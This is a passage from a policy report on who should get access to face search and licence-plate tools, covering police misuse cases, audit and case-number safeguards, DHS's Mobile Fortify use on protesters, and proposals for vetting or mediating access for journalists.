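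Some people without access get an approved colleague to search for them instead of borrowing a password. In Hall County, Georgia, a deputy resigned after running ten searches for a co-worker who had no access. A New York fire official did the police a similar favour by running a Clearview search for them. It identified a student from pictures of his school play, formal and graduation, although police policy allowed searches only of arrest and parole photographs, according to Biometric Update's *Unlawful use of facial recognition by police erodes public trust in biometrics*.

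Flock made multi-factor authentication compulsory in August 2026, according to *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards* by its chief executive, Langley (2026). Users now need a second proof, such as a code, as well as a password. This makes a stolen password much less useful, but it can't stop an officer who is willing to pass on the code or run the search herself.

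### Approved users who search for private reasons

The broadest count of misuse by police is ten years old. The Associated Press' *Across US, Police Officers Abuse Confidential Databases* was based on requests to all 50 states and about three dozen large police departments for records from 2013 to 2015. It found more than 325 instances in which people who had misused databases of criminal histories and driver details lost their jobs, resigned or were suspended. In more than 250 others, they received a reprimand, counselling or similarly light discipline. The records for another 90 or so did not specify the discipline.

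The figures include some civilian staff and some minor breaches, such as officers checking their own car registration. They still undercount the misuse, because some departments produced no records and many searches go unnoticed. Targets included ex-partners, neighbours and at least one journalist, whom two Miami-Dade officers looked up after he aired unflattering stories about their department.

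Licence-plate readers let police follow people as well as look them up. The Washington Post's *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026) found that authorities had accused at least 50 officers of misusing plate readers. In 26 of the cases, investigators or prosecutors said the officers had spied on wives, girlfriends, exes, exes' new partners or women they wanted to meet.

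Face search has produced fewer public cases. In 2024, police in Evansville, Indiana, discovered that an officer had been running personal searches on Clearview (Smalley, *Indiana cop who used Clearview AI facial recognition tech for personal reasons*). The police chief, Phillip Smith, suspended him for 21 days without pay and recommended his dismissal, but the officer resigned before a decision (Smith, *EPD Chief Phillip Smith Accepts Officer Resignation for Misconduct*). In Seattle, an outside complaint in 2020 about an officer's use of Clearview led to a one-day suspension, according to the city's police watchdog, Seattle OPA.

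These cases cannot show how common misuse is. The Post counted 46 cases involving Flock's system, which has 140,000 active users, a rate of about 0.03 per cent. But that count includes only people who were caught and whose cases became public. A 2013 audit in Minnesota found that more than half of the 11,000 law enforcement staff who used a state driver database had made searches that appeared questionable, though many of those searches may have had a good reason that nobody wrote down.

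### What a stricter check changes

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a face search account and 20 of them are impostors. An ordinary check stops 90 per cent of the impostors but also refuses 10 per cent of the genuine applicants. It therefore admits 2 impostors and 882 genuine users, and turns away 98 genuine applicants. If 1 per cent of the 882 later misuse the tool, there will be about 9 misusers, more than four times the number of impostors admitted.

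A stricter check might stop 99 per cent of impostors but reject 30 per cent of genuine applicants, because it requires documents that many freelancers don't have. The last column of the table is for the ordinary check, on the assumption that better supervision halves misuse by genuine users. All the numbers are invented, and the fractions are averages.

| | No check | Ordinary check | Stricter check | Ordinary check and better supervision |
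|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impostors admitted | 20 | 2 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Genuine applicants admitted | 980 | 882 | 686 | 882 |
| Genuine applicants refused | 0 | 98 | 294 | 98 |
| Genuine users who misuse the tool | 9.8 | 8.8 | 6.9 | 4.4 |
| Everyone who misuses it | 29.8 | 10.8 | 7.1 | 6.4 |

The ordinary check is worth having because it removes nearly two-thirds of the people who would misuse the tool. Making it stricter is much harder to justify. The supplier turns away another 196 genuine applicants to keep out about two impostors and two genuine users who would have misused the tool. It avoids those two users only because it has fewer users overall, and 1 per cent of the remaining ones still misuse the tool. Better supervision prevents slightly more misuse without refusing anybody else.

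The result depends heavily on the assumption that 1 per cent of genuine users misuse the tool. With the ordinary check, genuine users outnumber impostors among abusers only if more than about 0.23 per cent of genuine users, or 2 in 882, misuse it. At the rate of the publicly known Flock cases, 0.3 of the 882 would do so, and impostors would be the larger group.

The number of people who misuse a tool is also a poor measure of harm. An impostor applies to misuse the tool and may take thousands of records, as happened at ChoicePoint. But one approved user can do a lot of harm too. Prosecutors in Lufkin, Texas, have charged an officer who allegedly ran more than 10,000 searches for his ex-girlfriend and people she knew.

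### How misuse comes to light

Victims have found more of the known cases than supervisors have. The Institute for Justice's *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests* (2026) says that most of the dozens of cases it analysed emerged after victims went to the police, typically to report stalking, and that internal investigations first uncovered only a few. The institute's list has since grown, and now attributes at least six discoveries to internal audits and at least five to questions from reporters.

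The cases below show the range of misuse, and all but the last involve license plate readers. Several are still before the courts, so some of the search counts are allegations.

| Place | Searches | How the case came to light | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milwaukee, Wisconsin | Nearly 180 | A victim checked a published log | Criminal charge and resignation |
| Katy, Texas | More than 2,000 | The officer's ex-wife complained | Dismissal and indictment |
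| Pinellas County, Florida | 300 | Reporters noticed a pattern in search data | Arrest |
| Little Rock, Arkansas | 28 | Audit | Dismissal |
| Shively, Kentucky | 2,048 | Automated review | Suspension and criminal charges |
| Evansville, Indiana (face search) | Not published | Audit before a contract renewal | Suspension and resignation |

The Milwaukee victim found the searches on a website that collects police logs released by local governments. Such discoveries may become rarer because Flock has started removing identifying details from some of those logs, according to Urban Milwaukee's *Milwaukee Cop Used Flock Cameras to Track Romantic Partner* (2026).

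A public log is even less likely to help people find out whether someone has searched for their face. A driver can type her number plate into a website to see whether it has been searched, but a published log of face searches would have to contain faces, or names that may be wrong. It would also expose the people whom journalists are investigating. Someone inside the organisation, or an outside auditor, would therefore have to check the searches.

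The counts also depend on where people look. In late August 2026, 57 of the 170 incidents in the institute's database were in Georgia (Jarrett, 2026, *Database Shows Abuse of License Plate Readers; Police Defend Their Use*). Georgia's officers may abuse license plate readers more than others do, but its police forces had also been auditing their systems, and *Flock camera abuse allegations mount after company rolls out audit tool* (Croft, 2026) connects the new allegations with those audits.

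### What a required case number catches

A query log is useful to an investigator only if it records the reason for each search. Police in Norfolk, Virginia, ran 230,000 searches in two years and gave only "cj", "stolen" or "inv" as the reason for almost a third of them, according to the Institute for Justice. One officer was able to enter "la la la la" repeatedly. Police in Fall River, Massachusetts, made more than 15,000 searches in 2025, and some of the reasons were single letters or a full stop, according to The New Bedford Light's *Fall River police entered vague, nonsensical reasons for Flock searches*.

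In July 2025, Flock gave agencies the option of requiring a case number for searches. It says it will require one for every police search by the end of 2026, except for emergency searches, which an administrator must review afterwards. Max Isaacs of New York University's Policing Project told the Post there was "no reason the system shouldn't have been designed that way to begin with" (The Washington Post's *Flock unveils changes after Post report on police misuse of its network* (2026)).

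Requiring a case number prevents lazy entries, but only a person who opens the case file can tell whether the search belongs to it. Clearview already required officers to enter a case number, according to FindBiometrics' *Indiana Cop Used Clearview AI to Perform Searches Unrelated to Casework*, and the Evansville officer had entered one. The number still helped, because once his chief became suspicious, the chief could compare the searches with the case and show they were unrelated. That would have been much harder if the officer had only had to enter a reason such as "investigation".

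Journalists rarely have case numbers. A newsroom could give each investigation a reference and name the editor responsible. An editor would still have to check that the searches matched the investigation, and a freelancer working alone has nobody to do this.

### What audits catch

Many police departments had logs but did not read them. Police in Katy had no record of auditing the accused officer's searches before his ex-wife complained in October 2025, according to Covering Katy News' *Katy Police Department strengthens Flock oversight but has no records of audits*. Prosecutors say his misuse began almost a year earlier.

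Random audits are good at catching people who search repeatedly. If a supervisor reviews a random share p of all searches, the chance of reviewing at least one of an officer's n improper searches is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a supervisor reviews 1 per cent of searches, there is a 1 per cent chance that they will see an officer's single improper search, and a 63 per cent chance that they will see at least one if the officer makes 100. The supervisor must then also recognise that the search was improper.

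Automated review covers every search but also relies largely on repetition. Flock's tool, Audit Assistance, looks for patterns such as repeated searches for one plate or a burst of activity in the middle of the night. In Shively, it flagged an officer on a Monday in August 2026, and he was in custody by Tuesday. KSL's *Police officer arrested after tracking ex-girlfriend on Flock camera system* reports that he allegedly made 2,048 searches for two vehicles registered to his child's mother, including 241 while she had a protection order against him. The searches had ended in May, about three months before the alert, so it came too late to protect her from them.

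This kind of review would probably catch less misuse of face search. A stalker who follows a car has to search again whenever it moves, but a single face search can reveal where a woman works, and a photo geolocation tool may need only one picture to find her home. The Evansville audit succeeded partly because the officer searched far more than his work could explain, and because his pictures looked different from the surveillance images police normally use. The second clue would be less useful in a newsroom, where reporters have good reasons to run searches on pictures from social media.

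Nobody outside Flock knows how many abusers its tool misses or how often it flags honest officers. The company won't publish its criteria because it says doing so would help people avoid detection. The ACLU's Marlow points out that no one has independently evaluated the tool. Human reviewers have limits too, and the Institute for Justice (2026) says those in Norfolk were too short-staffed to review the records effectively.

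Alerts from other systems can help reveal misuse. In New Zealand, an officer apparently sent sensitive information from a police email account to a personal one. This set off a security alert, and the audit that followed found database searches that did not seem related to work, according to IPCA's *Police officer resigned during investigation into misuse of Police information* (2025).

An audit also needs an independent auditor. In some American towns the police chief administers the Flock account, and several chiefs are among the accused. One of them, in Braselton, Georgia, searched for his ex-girlfriend and her teenage daughter about 600 times. She told the Post she had not felt safe reporting him to the agency he led. Clearview's system has the same weakness, because each agency supplies its own administrator. Even an independent auditor has very little to examine where there is no log,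 as with the London police's visits to PimEyes.

### What suspension can and can't do

An approved user can keep searching until someone closes their account. In Akron, Ohio, an officer could still search Flock while on leave after a fatal shooting, and again during a later suspension. A former deputy in Oakland County, Michigan, is under investigation for allegedly using the system after leaving the job. Suppliers can prevent this by linking accounts to staff records, so that access ends when someone leaves the job or goes on leave.

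Flock plans to lock accounts automatically when it detects abnormal activity and keep them locked until an administrator reviews them. This could prevent months of tracking with plate readers. It would help less with face search, because a stalker who has already found a woman's address would still have it after losing his account.

A quick suspension can also punish the wrong person. A reporter who searches for the same soldier 40 times in a night may be about to publish. A supplier that locks accounts automatically therefore needs someone who can review the locks quickly, including at weekends.

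### Whether imperfect vetting deters casual abuse

Supporters of vetting can argue that it deters casual abuse even though it fails in all these ways. Many people who would upload a stranger's photo to an open website on a whim would not forge a credential or run the search under their own name.

The earlier example leaves out deterrence because it assumes that the same 20 impostors seek access whether or not there is a check. Suppose instead that 100 stalkers would use an open tool, but only 20 would apply for a vetted one, and 2 of them would get in. Vetting would then deter 80 people and catch 18. Most of the benefit comes from people who never apply, so it doesn't appear in any log.

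This is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. When GeoSpy closed to the public, it shut out people who had openly asked for help with stalking. Nobody appears to have measured how many of them gave up and how many found another tool.

The police officers in the Associated Press investigation knew that their searches could be audited and that they could be fired or charged for misuse, and some misused the databases anyway. But there might have been far more misuse without the warnings.

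Weak punishment probably reduces any deterrent effect. A former California deputy who used Flock as part of a stalking campaign went to prison for six years. But an Idaho sheriff who repeatedly searched for his wife's car faced no charges, and his successor asked what would deter anyone else. The attorney general said that misusing a plate reader was not a standalone crime in Idaho.

Researchers could use Flock's new rules to test whether automated review deters misuse. About a third of Flock's police customers had turned it on voluntarily by August 2026, and the rest must do so by the end of the year. If Flock or the agencies released the data, researchers could compare how often officers repeatedly searched for the same private car before and after the change. Arrests for misuse would be a poor measure, because better detection can increase them even while misuse is falling.

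## Whether vetting favours police and states

The officers who used plate readers to stalk ex-partners were breaking their employers' rules. Critics of vetting also worry about agencies that follow their own rules and still turn the tools on people who watch them. Their argument has three steps:

1. Suppliers and regulators find official status easier to recognise than any other, so they admit police and government agencies first.
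2. Independent investigators often investigate officials.
3. Deciding access by status therefore weakens scrutiny of the people who get it.

### Whom suppliers and regulators admit

Police departments are easier to vet than volunteers because they have a government email domain, a legal mandate and a public budget. A volunteer who geolocates videos of air strikes has none of these, so a supplier would have to read and judge her work. Clearview, which supplies face search, accepts agencies and, in principle, public defenders, but has no route for reporters. OpenAI's only example of an approved exception to its usage policy is also for government work.

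Ease of checking is only part of the explanation. Clearview gave up most private customers to settle a lawsuit, and Graylark had police buyers with money. Both reasons would remain even if freelancers could be verified perfectly.

Other vetting schemes favour journalists or researchers. InVID-WeVerify registers journalists, fact-checkers and researchers, and the EU's company ownership rules presume that journalists who cover money laundering have a legitimate interest. The EU's vetted-researcher scheme is for research organisations, though it had apparently approved nobody by mid-September 2026. The claim that vetting favours police and states is therefore right about specialist tools that can identify a stranger or locate a home, but wrong about vetting in general.

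### Whom independent investigators investigate

States commit or tolerate many of the abuses that human rights groups document, so the person investigators want to identify in a photo is often a soldier, a police officer or a prison guard. The IStories reporters, for example, were looking for a soldier. In many other investigations, though, reporters and police have the same aim, as when journalists looked for Daniela Klette.

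A reporter investigating a police officer can hardly ask his department to run a face search for her, because his colleagues would learn what she is working on.

### How Mobile Fortify works

The third step is the hardest to test, and much of the evidence comes from immigration enforcement in the United States. ICE and CBP, both part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), use a phone app called Mobile Fortify to identify people they meet in the street. ICE has used it since 20 May 2025, according to DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory*.

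The agent photographs a person's face, and the app sends the picture to the Traveler Verification Service, which CBP built to check travellers at the border. If the service finds no match, the agent photographs the person's fingers, and the app compares the prints with the government's largest biometric collection. The app can also read text on identity documents. A match brings up biographical details and shows whether the person is under an order to leave the country.

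People cannot refuse a face scan by ICE agents. Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people* quotes a DHS privacy document under which agents may scan anyone, regardless of citizenship, and DHS keeps the photographs for 15 years even without a match. CBP had accepted limits on how long it kept travellers' pictures and had let citizens opt out. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit casts new light on ICE, CBP’s expanding biometric, visual surveillance dragnet* describes a lawsuit in which Illinois and Chicago argue that DHS abandoned those limits when it began using the technology on the streets.

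According to the same lawsuit, DHS had used the app in the field more than 100,000 times by January 2026. Estimates of how many images the app draws on range from 200 million, in Democracy Now!'s *ICE Agents Film Minnesota Protesters & Immigrants* (2026), to 1.2 billion, in Bloomberg Law's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database*, perhaps because they count different databases.

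The government runs Mobile Fortify for its own agents, so no outside supplier decides who may use it. Much of the state's advantage therefore comes from passport, visa and border photographs that private investigators would not have even if Clearview and Graylark let everyone use their tools.

The app went into use before its internal checks were complete. DHS's 2025 inventory lists it as deployed and high-impact, but lists its pre-deployment testing, impact assessment, independent review and appeal process as still in progress.

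An appeal could matter to someone like Mubashir Khalif Hussen, a 20-year-old American citizen. His lawyer, Nathan Freed Wessler of the ACLU, told Democracy Now! that agents in Minnesota seized Hussen, ignored his offers to show his passport card, and drove him to a facility where they insisted on scanning his face. They let him go after the scan, once he had persuaded them to look at the card.

### The app for local police

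DHS has a similar app for local police, the ICE Task Force Module. Cox (2026) revealed it in *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces*, using an internal privacy document that gives a launch date of September 2025. Its likely users are officers whose departments have agreed to make immigration arrests for ICE. About 1,300 agencies have such an agreement, according to NPR's *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app*.

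The app compares a face with more than 250 million government records, including visa records. It then either tells the officer not to detain the person or supplies a reference code to get more information from ICE. DHS keeps these photographs for 15 years and acknowledges in its document that some will show American citizens.

At a false-match rate of one in a million, a search this large would produce about 250 false candidates, so the app needs a much stricter threshold.

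A police department gets the app through its agreement with ICE, so access depends on the department's status. Clare Garvie of New York University's Policing Project told NPR it was unclear whether officers must suspect someone of anything before scanning them. States can still block this access by banning the agreements. In August 2026 a federal judge let New York keep its ban, according to IBTimes UK's *Federal Judge Blocks New York ICE Mask Ban*, though several Republican county leaders said they would defy the ban.

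### Searches for protesters and observers

In June 2026 the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, told Congress that his department had used facial recognition on people outside Delaney Hall, an immigration detention centre in New Jersey. It had recognised some of them from protests in Oregon.

Agents had apparently done the same in Minnesota. In The New York Times' *How ICE already knows who Minneapolis protesters are*, three current and former DHS officials said that ICE was using Mobile Fortify and Clearview there, and that it also used its surveillance tools to track citizens who had protested. The newspaper reviewed two photographs of agents scanning protesters' faces with their phones. The officials described several tools together, so it is unclear whether agents searched for protesters on Clearview.

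The most detailed evidence about observers comes from Maine. In January 2026 Xenia Pantos, an occupational therapist, stopped for a few minutes to watch masked agents in Portland. Hours later a man who said he was from DHS called Pantos's spouse, Carly Williams, and warned that people who watched agents were going on a domestic terrorist watch list, according to NPR's *ICE denies having a protester database* (2026).

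The couple and two other observers are suing. Protect Democracy's *Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction and Incorporated Memorandum of Law* (2026) argues that the agent who called also put Williams in an investigative database, and that border officers later detained the couple because of that entry. The agent allegedly made records on other observers for being "professional protestors". The motion says agents led observers to the observers' own homes to intimidate them, and that a DHS witness testified that agents were allowed to do this.

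This is one side's account, based on evidence about two of the 24 ICE teams in Maine. The government had told the court that the threats were empty and contrary to policy. The court refused emergency relief early in the case because it could not tell whether the agents were following a policy or acting on their own.

Face search may have had little to do with it. The caller asked Williams who else drove her car, which suggests he had looked up a number plate. Sheera Frenkel of The New York Times told KQED about a woman in Minnesota who was following an agent's car when he addressed her by name. The woman did not know whether he had used her plate or her face. These cases are good evidence that agents identify people who watch them, but weaker evidence that they need face search to do it.

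Williams and Pantos have stopped observing, and the other two plaintiffs have cut back or now take precautions. This reduces scrutiny, as the third step predicts, but giving observers access to Clearview would not have prevented it. If agents deter observers by identifying them, the remedy is to limit whom DHS may search for and what it may keep.

### The government's reasons

DHS says Mobile Fortify helps agents with little information confirm who people are without consulting several separate systems. Agents do not know a person's status when they first meet, which gives them a practical reason to scan citizens too. Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed (2026) note this in *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push*, although they strongly oppose the practice. They add that errors fall hardest on Black migrants, whom agents are more likely to scan and whom the software recognises less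 reliably.

Todd Lyons, then ICE's acting director, addressed protests in an April 2026 letter to members of Congress. He said the agency collected information to identify people it reasonably believed were involved in breaking federal law, and to protect officers and buildings. He denied that it kept a database of protesters.

Some searches of this kind are easy to defend. Several people arrested at Delaney Hall are accused of assaulting officers. Jouvenal and Hsu (2020) reported in *Facial recognition used to identify Lafayette Square protester accused of assault* that police used the technology in 2020 to identify a man who, according to charging documents, had punched an officer during a protest near the White House. According to Stanford CIS's *FBI uses facial recognition technology*, the law professor Catherine Crump called the FBI's use of it to find a protester at an ICE building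 in Portland, Oregon, "as justifiable as it gets". She also said the country had done a poor job of regulating the technology.

The officer-safety argument is weak because officials define threats so broadly. DHS officials have called filming agents and posting the videos "doxxing". Mullin warned that his department would find and arrest people, including those who "verbally assault" officers. Under such definitions, officer safety could justify identifying almost anyone who films agents.

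ICE has also qualified its denials. In February Lyons told Congress there was no database for protesters. In his April letter he repeated this but, as NPR reported, acknowledged that ICE kept official records of encounters with people it had not arrested. He said DHS had no "separate, standalone database" of these people. According to Mother Jones' *ICE finds a new way to dodge Congress* (2026), in May another official answered a senator's questions by discussing the government-wide terrorist watchlist, which the senator had not asked about.

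According to Biometric Update's *Class action challenges DHS’ use of facial recognition against protesters*, two ICE officials had meanwhile told Reuters that an internal system held names, photographs and number plates of people whose behaviour seemed suspicious. All of these statements could be true if the records are in a general investigative system, though that would do little to reassure the people listed in it.

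### Identifying officers by face

In 2020 Christopher Howell, an activist in Portland, Oregon, was using face search to identify police officers who did not show their names. The city had banned facial recognition, but the ban did not cover individuals, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition utilized by protestors around the world to identify police*.

The artist Kyle McDonald launched a Los Angeles version, FuckLAPD.com, after immigration raids in 2025 during which officers concealed their identities. The site compares a user's photograph of an officer with more than 9,000 official headshots of current and retired police. TRT World reports that the matching happens on the user's device, without sending the picture anywhere, and that the site rejects blurred images. The headshots came from public records lawsuits. The city later went to court over the material and paid $300,000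 towards its opponents' legal fees.

The site searches photographs of only 9,000 police officers, so it does not need to vet its users to protect private people. A stalker who uploads a woman's photograph cannot find her unless she has worked for the police. The small collection also makes false matches rarer. At a false-match rate of one in a million per comparison, someone who is not in the collection has less than a 1 in 100 chance of matching any officer. But federal agents and sheriff's deputies are not in the collection either, so any name the site gives for one of them will be wrong.

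Police unions object that the site exposes officers to retaliation and makes surveillance seem normal. Lyons, defending masks for ICE agents, said that people had published details about agents' families and that protesters had gone to his own home. The objection has some force. The profiles give work details, such as an officer's division, pay and probable email address, but a name can lead to a home address, which is the same danger a private person faces from PimEyes.

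An officer on duty is still in a different position, because he can detain people and use force in the public's name. People can't complain about him effectively unless they can identify him. A badge number would often be enough, and police forces that want to keep officers' names private could make sure the number is always visible.

Some politicians want to restrict naming instead. A Senate bill introduced in June 2025, the Protecting Law Enforcement from Doxxing Act, would make it a crime to publish a federal officer's name with intent to obstruct a criminal investigation or an immigration operation. The intent requirement should protect most reporting, but a reporter might not want to test that in court while officials describe filming as a threat. TRT World reports that Los Angeles city officials have lobbied for laws that could hide police identities entirely.

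Masks may matter more than any of this, because face search works badly on a covered face. In one ruling, a judge upheld New York's limits on cooperation with ICE but blocked its ban on masks for immigration agents. She thought the ban probably regulated federal officers unlawfully. Federal agents can therefore wear masks while scanning the faces of people who observe them.

### Police systems in China and Russia

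A status test also has to work in countries where police treat reporting as a threat. Reuters reported in November 2021 that the Chinese province of Henan had commissioned a surveillance system to track journalists and foreign students, among others. The tender described 3,000 face recognition cameras linked to official databases, and sorted journalists into red, yellow and green categories by how much they concerned the authorities. Reuters could not establish whether the system was operating, so the tender is evidence of what the police wanted but not of any arrest.

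Russia has used such a system. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights held that Russia had violated the rights to privacy and free expression of a man who carried a cardboard figure of a jailed protester on the Moscow metro. Police identified him from pictures online and found him in the metro a few days later, and the Court accepted that they had used facial recognition. Police could search for a reporter in the same way.

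If a supplier checked only whether a customer was a law enforcement agency, the Henan and Moscow police would both pass. The supplier would also have to ask which state employs the officers and what that state's courts allow, and the supplier may not want to tell a government that it has failed.

### Whether exclusion has stopped investigations

The third step also implies that some investigations fail because the investigator cannot get access, but the evidence for this is thin. When GeoSpy closed to the public, fact-checkers and journalists lost a tool they had been using, but the accounts of its closure include no example of an investigation that stopped as a result. Those users could turn to general AI models, and anyone who can't get a Clearview account can pay for PimEyes. Failed investigations are also hard to see from outside, since a reporter who never identifies a soldier usually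 has nothing to publish.

Other kinds of exclusion are better documented. Ireland delayed a Dutch team seeking TikTok data on Romania's 2024 election by refusing an application under the Digital Services Act. Under American sanctions on the International Criminal Court, people in the United States risked penalties for advising its prosecutors. One of them was Matthew Smith, whose organisation, Fortify Rights, helps the court investigate mass murder and torture in Myanmar.

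In July 2025, a federal judge barred the government from punishing Smith and another advocate, and in September 2026 refused to dismiss their case, according to the ACLU's *Court Denies Trump Administration’s Bid to Dismiss Case Challenging ICC Sanctions* (2026). The sanctions show that a government can obstruct human rights investigators when it dislikes the institution they work with, but they involved no search tool. The claim that exclusion from face search and photo geolocation tools has blocked human rights investigations is a plausible inference but not yet established.

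### Whether police answer to the courts

Defenders of police access reply that police, unlike the public, answer to courts. In one case, a court did restrain DHS. After David Streever sent Lyons an insulting email, ICE agents looked for him at his home, an airport and a hotel, and left him a notice saying he might have broken the law. In September 2026 a judge stopped DHS from acting on the notice while Streever's lawsuit continues, according to NPR's *Judge blocks DHS from acting against a man over a harsh email* (2026).

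Streever could sue because the agents told him they were looking for him. Someone whose face an agent searches from across the street may never find out. Even people who do find out can wait a long time, as did the Maine observers, who met the agents in January and were still asking for an injunction in October. *Advocates Sue Trump Administration Over Secret Dossiers on ICE Watchers* (Wilkins, 2026) reports on a suit filed in July alleging that DHS broke federal privacy law by secretly collecting data on people who document ICE.

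Oversight outside the courts has been weak. *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) argues that DHS and ICE have fallen short of even the Trump administration's minimal standards for disclosing their use of AI. DHS policy forbids using AI for improper large-scale monitoring of individuals, but the department's chief AI officer can waive any requirement, including that one. In FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology argues that rules the department can waive are not really rules.

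Congress may soon do more to oversee DHS. Representative Delia Ramirez said in November that DHS had not answered ten of her oversight inquiries, and she plans investigations when Democrats take control of both chambers in January. She and 26 colleagues have also asked Clearview and 11 other suppliers about their work for DHS, according to Biometric Update's *US House Democrats seek records from 12 DHS surveillance vendors*. This partly supports the reply, because voters can change who oversees DHS but have no such control over PimEyes customers.

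The other half of the reply is overstated. A newspaper that names the wrong man can face a libel suit, and its editor can dismiss the reporter. An anonymous social media account is much harder to hold responsible.

### Errors by journalists and the spread of surveillance

Journalists can do serious harm with these tools. Henk van Ess named the wrong woman after a PimEyes search, and a false accusation of a war crime would be far worse. Police make the same kind of mistake and can arrest people because of it. But a published error reaches readers immediately, whereas a police error can stay in a case file until someone corrects it. This is a good reason to require reporters to find other evidence before they publish, but not to let only police run the searches, because police need other evidence just as much.

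The Klette case is a different kind of counterexample, because journalists could run a search that German police could not lawfully run. It shows that the imbalance depends on each country's law, and that private access can become an argument for expanding police access.

Privacy groups' main objection is that if the problem is police being able to search billions of faces, giving reporters the same power adds searchers and does nothing to protect the people in the collection. An observer in Maine would be no safer from ICE if a newspaper could search for her too. On this view, the imbalance is a reason to take access away from police.

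A collection limited to officials avoids most of this objection, because it exposes only people who hold public power. But it would not help a reporter who has a picture of a foreign soldier and no official headshots to compare it with.

### Which disagreements are about facts

Both sides now rely mostly on individual cases, and some of their disputes would end if the right records became public. DHS could use its query logs to report how often agents searched for observers by face and how often by number plate. Suppliers could count the journalists they turn away, and researchers could ask those journalists what happened to their investigations. Police unions could document how many officers were threatened or attacked after someone identified them by face, and how serious the incidents were.

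Other disputes would remain. People who think officers give up anonymity when they put on a uniform will support the Los Angeles site even if it leads to some harassment, while people who put the safety of officers' families first may oppose it even if it exposes misconduct. Better data would show how much harassment and misconduct there is, but people would still have to decide how much of one to accept to prevent the other.

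People also disagree about whether the state's power is a reason to give police these tools. Supporters of police-only sale believe that police duties and powers make them the right people to hold a dangerous tool. A civil liberties lawyer may see the power to detain people as a reason to be most careful about giving police the tool. Those who object to collecting the photos at all would not accept any list of approved users, however fairly a supplier drew it up.

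## Ways to admit independent investigators

There are four main ways to give freelancers and small human rights groups access to face search and photo geolocation tools: an independent vetting body, a trusted organisation that runs searches for others, credentials that prove a role without revealing a name, and limits on what the tool can return. All but the anonymous credentials are already in use in some form, though mostly for other kinds of research.

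### An independent vetting body

A company that doesn't want to judge journalists itself can rely on an outside body, as Facebook did with fact-checkers. Facebook accepted only those who had signed the International Fact-Checking Network's code, according to the *International Fact-Checking Network fact-checkers' code of principles* (2016). The code requires signatories to be nonpartisan, disclose their funding, show their sources and methods, and correct errors openly.

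Applicants to IFCN pay a non-refundable $200 and fill in a form, which IFCN publishes if they pass. An outside assessor who knows the region reviews each application for $350. The applicant's fee doesn't cover this, so 1,000 applications would leave a $150,000 shortfall before other costs. A European network, EFCSN, also uses outside assessors, such as journalism professors who know the politics of the applicant's country.

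This kind of vetting is slow. *As threats grow, fact-checkers double down on standards, IFCN report finds* reports that the network reviewed 226 applications in 2024, including 165 renewals, and certified 116. The network had cut its average review time from as long as ten months to about six. It had earlier stopped accepting new applications for three and a half months because of a backlog, according to Poynter (2023).

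IFCN certifies organisations, so freelancers can't apply on their own. Publishing completed applications suits fact-checkers, who want readers to know who they are, but it could endanger someone investigating an army.

The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), an EU-funded project, began a pilot in October 2023 that tested outside vetting of academic researchers. *Report on the EDMO DSA Data Access Pilot* (Tromble and de Vreese, 2024) describes how a scholar led a mock vetting body and recruited experts to review researchers' requests for Meta and TikTok data. The experts advised the national regulators. One regulator gave their opinions significant weight, while another did more of its own checks.

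The researchers submitted proof of affiliation, a plan for using and protecting the data, and a conflict-of-interest form on which they confirmed that they were not working with any country's military, intelligence or law enforcement agencies. A vetting body for face search could use the same rule to stop police from gaining access as journalists. It would have to word the rule carefully to avoid excluding human rights groups that give evidence to prosecutors, or journalists like the podcast team that found Daniela Klette and passed its lead to the authorities.

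Fewer than half of the 15 experts approached were available, and several who took part struggled to apply the standards despite written guidance. Tromble and de Vreese recommended allowing 60 days for a decision rather than the 21 days in the draft EU rules. For breaking news, a vetting body would need a way to grant provisional access within a day or two.

Approval didn't guarantee access either. TikTok insisted that the researchers sign a contract. At least one of them was not comfortable signing it, and they never received the data. Meta offered 30 days of access, then agreed to 90, which was still too short for them to finish their analysis. A vetting body should therefore agree with the supplier in advance what approved users will get.

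An independent body to vet investigators for face search or photo geolocation tools is still only a proposal. EDMO's *Core Tasks and Principles for an Independent Intermediary Body* (2023) sets out plans for a permanent body, but it would cover research on platforms. A body for investigators could publish its criteria, commit to a deadline and let a separate panel hear appeals. The supplier would learn that an applicant had passed, but would not need to see her portfolio or plans.

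The criteria should also say what evidence is enough, such as two published investigations and a reference from an editor or human rights group. Transparency International, writing about company ownership registers, warns that case-by-case decisions take up activists' and journalists' time and are open to abuse. Fixed criteria reduce that risk, but they make it harder for someone working on their first investigation to get access.

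### Searches run by a trusted organisation

In a mediated search, a reporter sends her question to an organisation that has an account, instead of getting her own. Its staff run the search and return only what she needs.

OCCRP, the investigative journalism organisation behind Aleph, already runs a research desk, called ID, that takes requests for research on people, companies and assets. The desk has access to commercial databases that many small newsrooms could not afford. To make a request, a journalist in OCCRP's network logs in, fills in a form and gives the code name of her investigation, according to OCCRP's *Useful Links and Tidbits*. The desk's page lists a head of research and a team of six researchers in six countries, and OCCRP's *Year in Review* counts more than 1,360 requests. If those figures are for the same year, the researchers handled an average of more than 200 requests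 each. OCCRP does not mention face search in its description of the service.

WITNESS, a human rights group that helps people use video as evidence, runs a similar service for suspected deepfakes. Journalists and fact-checkers send in a clip, and specialists analyse it with tools most newsrooms lack, according to WITNESS's *Our Work on AI*. GIJN reports that about 40 experts took part in the pilot. The project analysed dozens of clips but investigated only six high-impact cases in depth.

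Experts are useful because the software's results need interpretation. WITNESS (2025) describes a clip on which detection tools worked very well because one person spoke to the camera with no background noise. The tools are less reliable on most suspect clips, which are messier. Similarly, a blurred battlefield picture is much harder for face search to match than a passport photograph.

A face search mediator could work as follows:

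1. The reporter submits the photograph, explains why the person matters and says what she needs to know.
2. A staff member decides whether the search is justified, and a colleague checks the decision.
3. They run the search and look for other evidence, such as a tattoo or a unit badge.
4. They return a name only if the evidence is strong. Otherwise they say that they found no reliable match.

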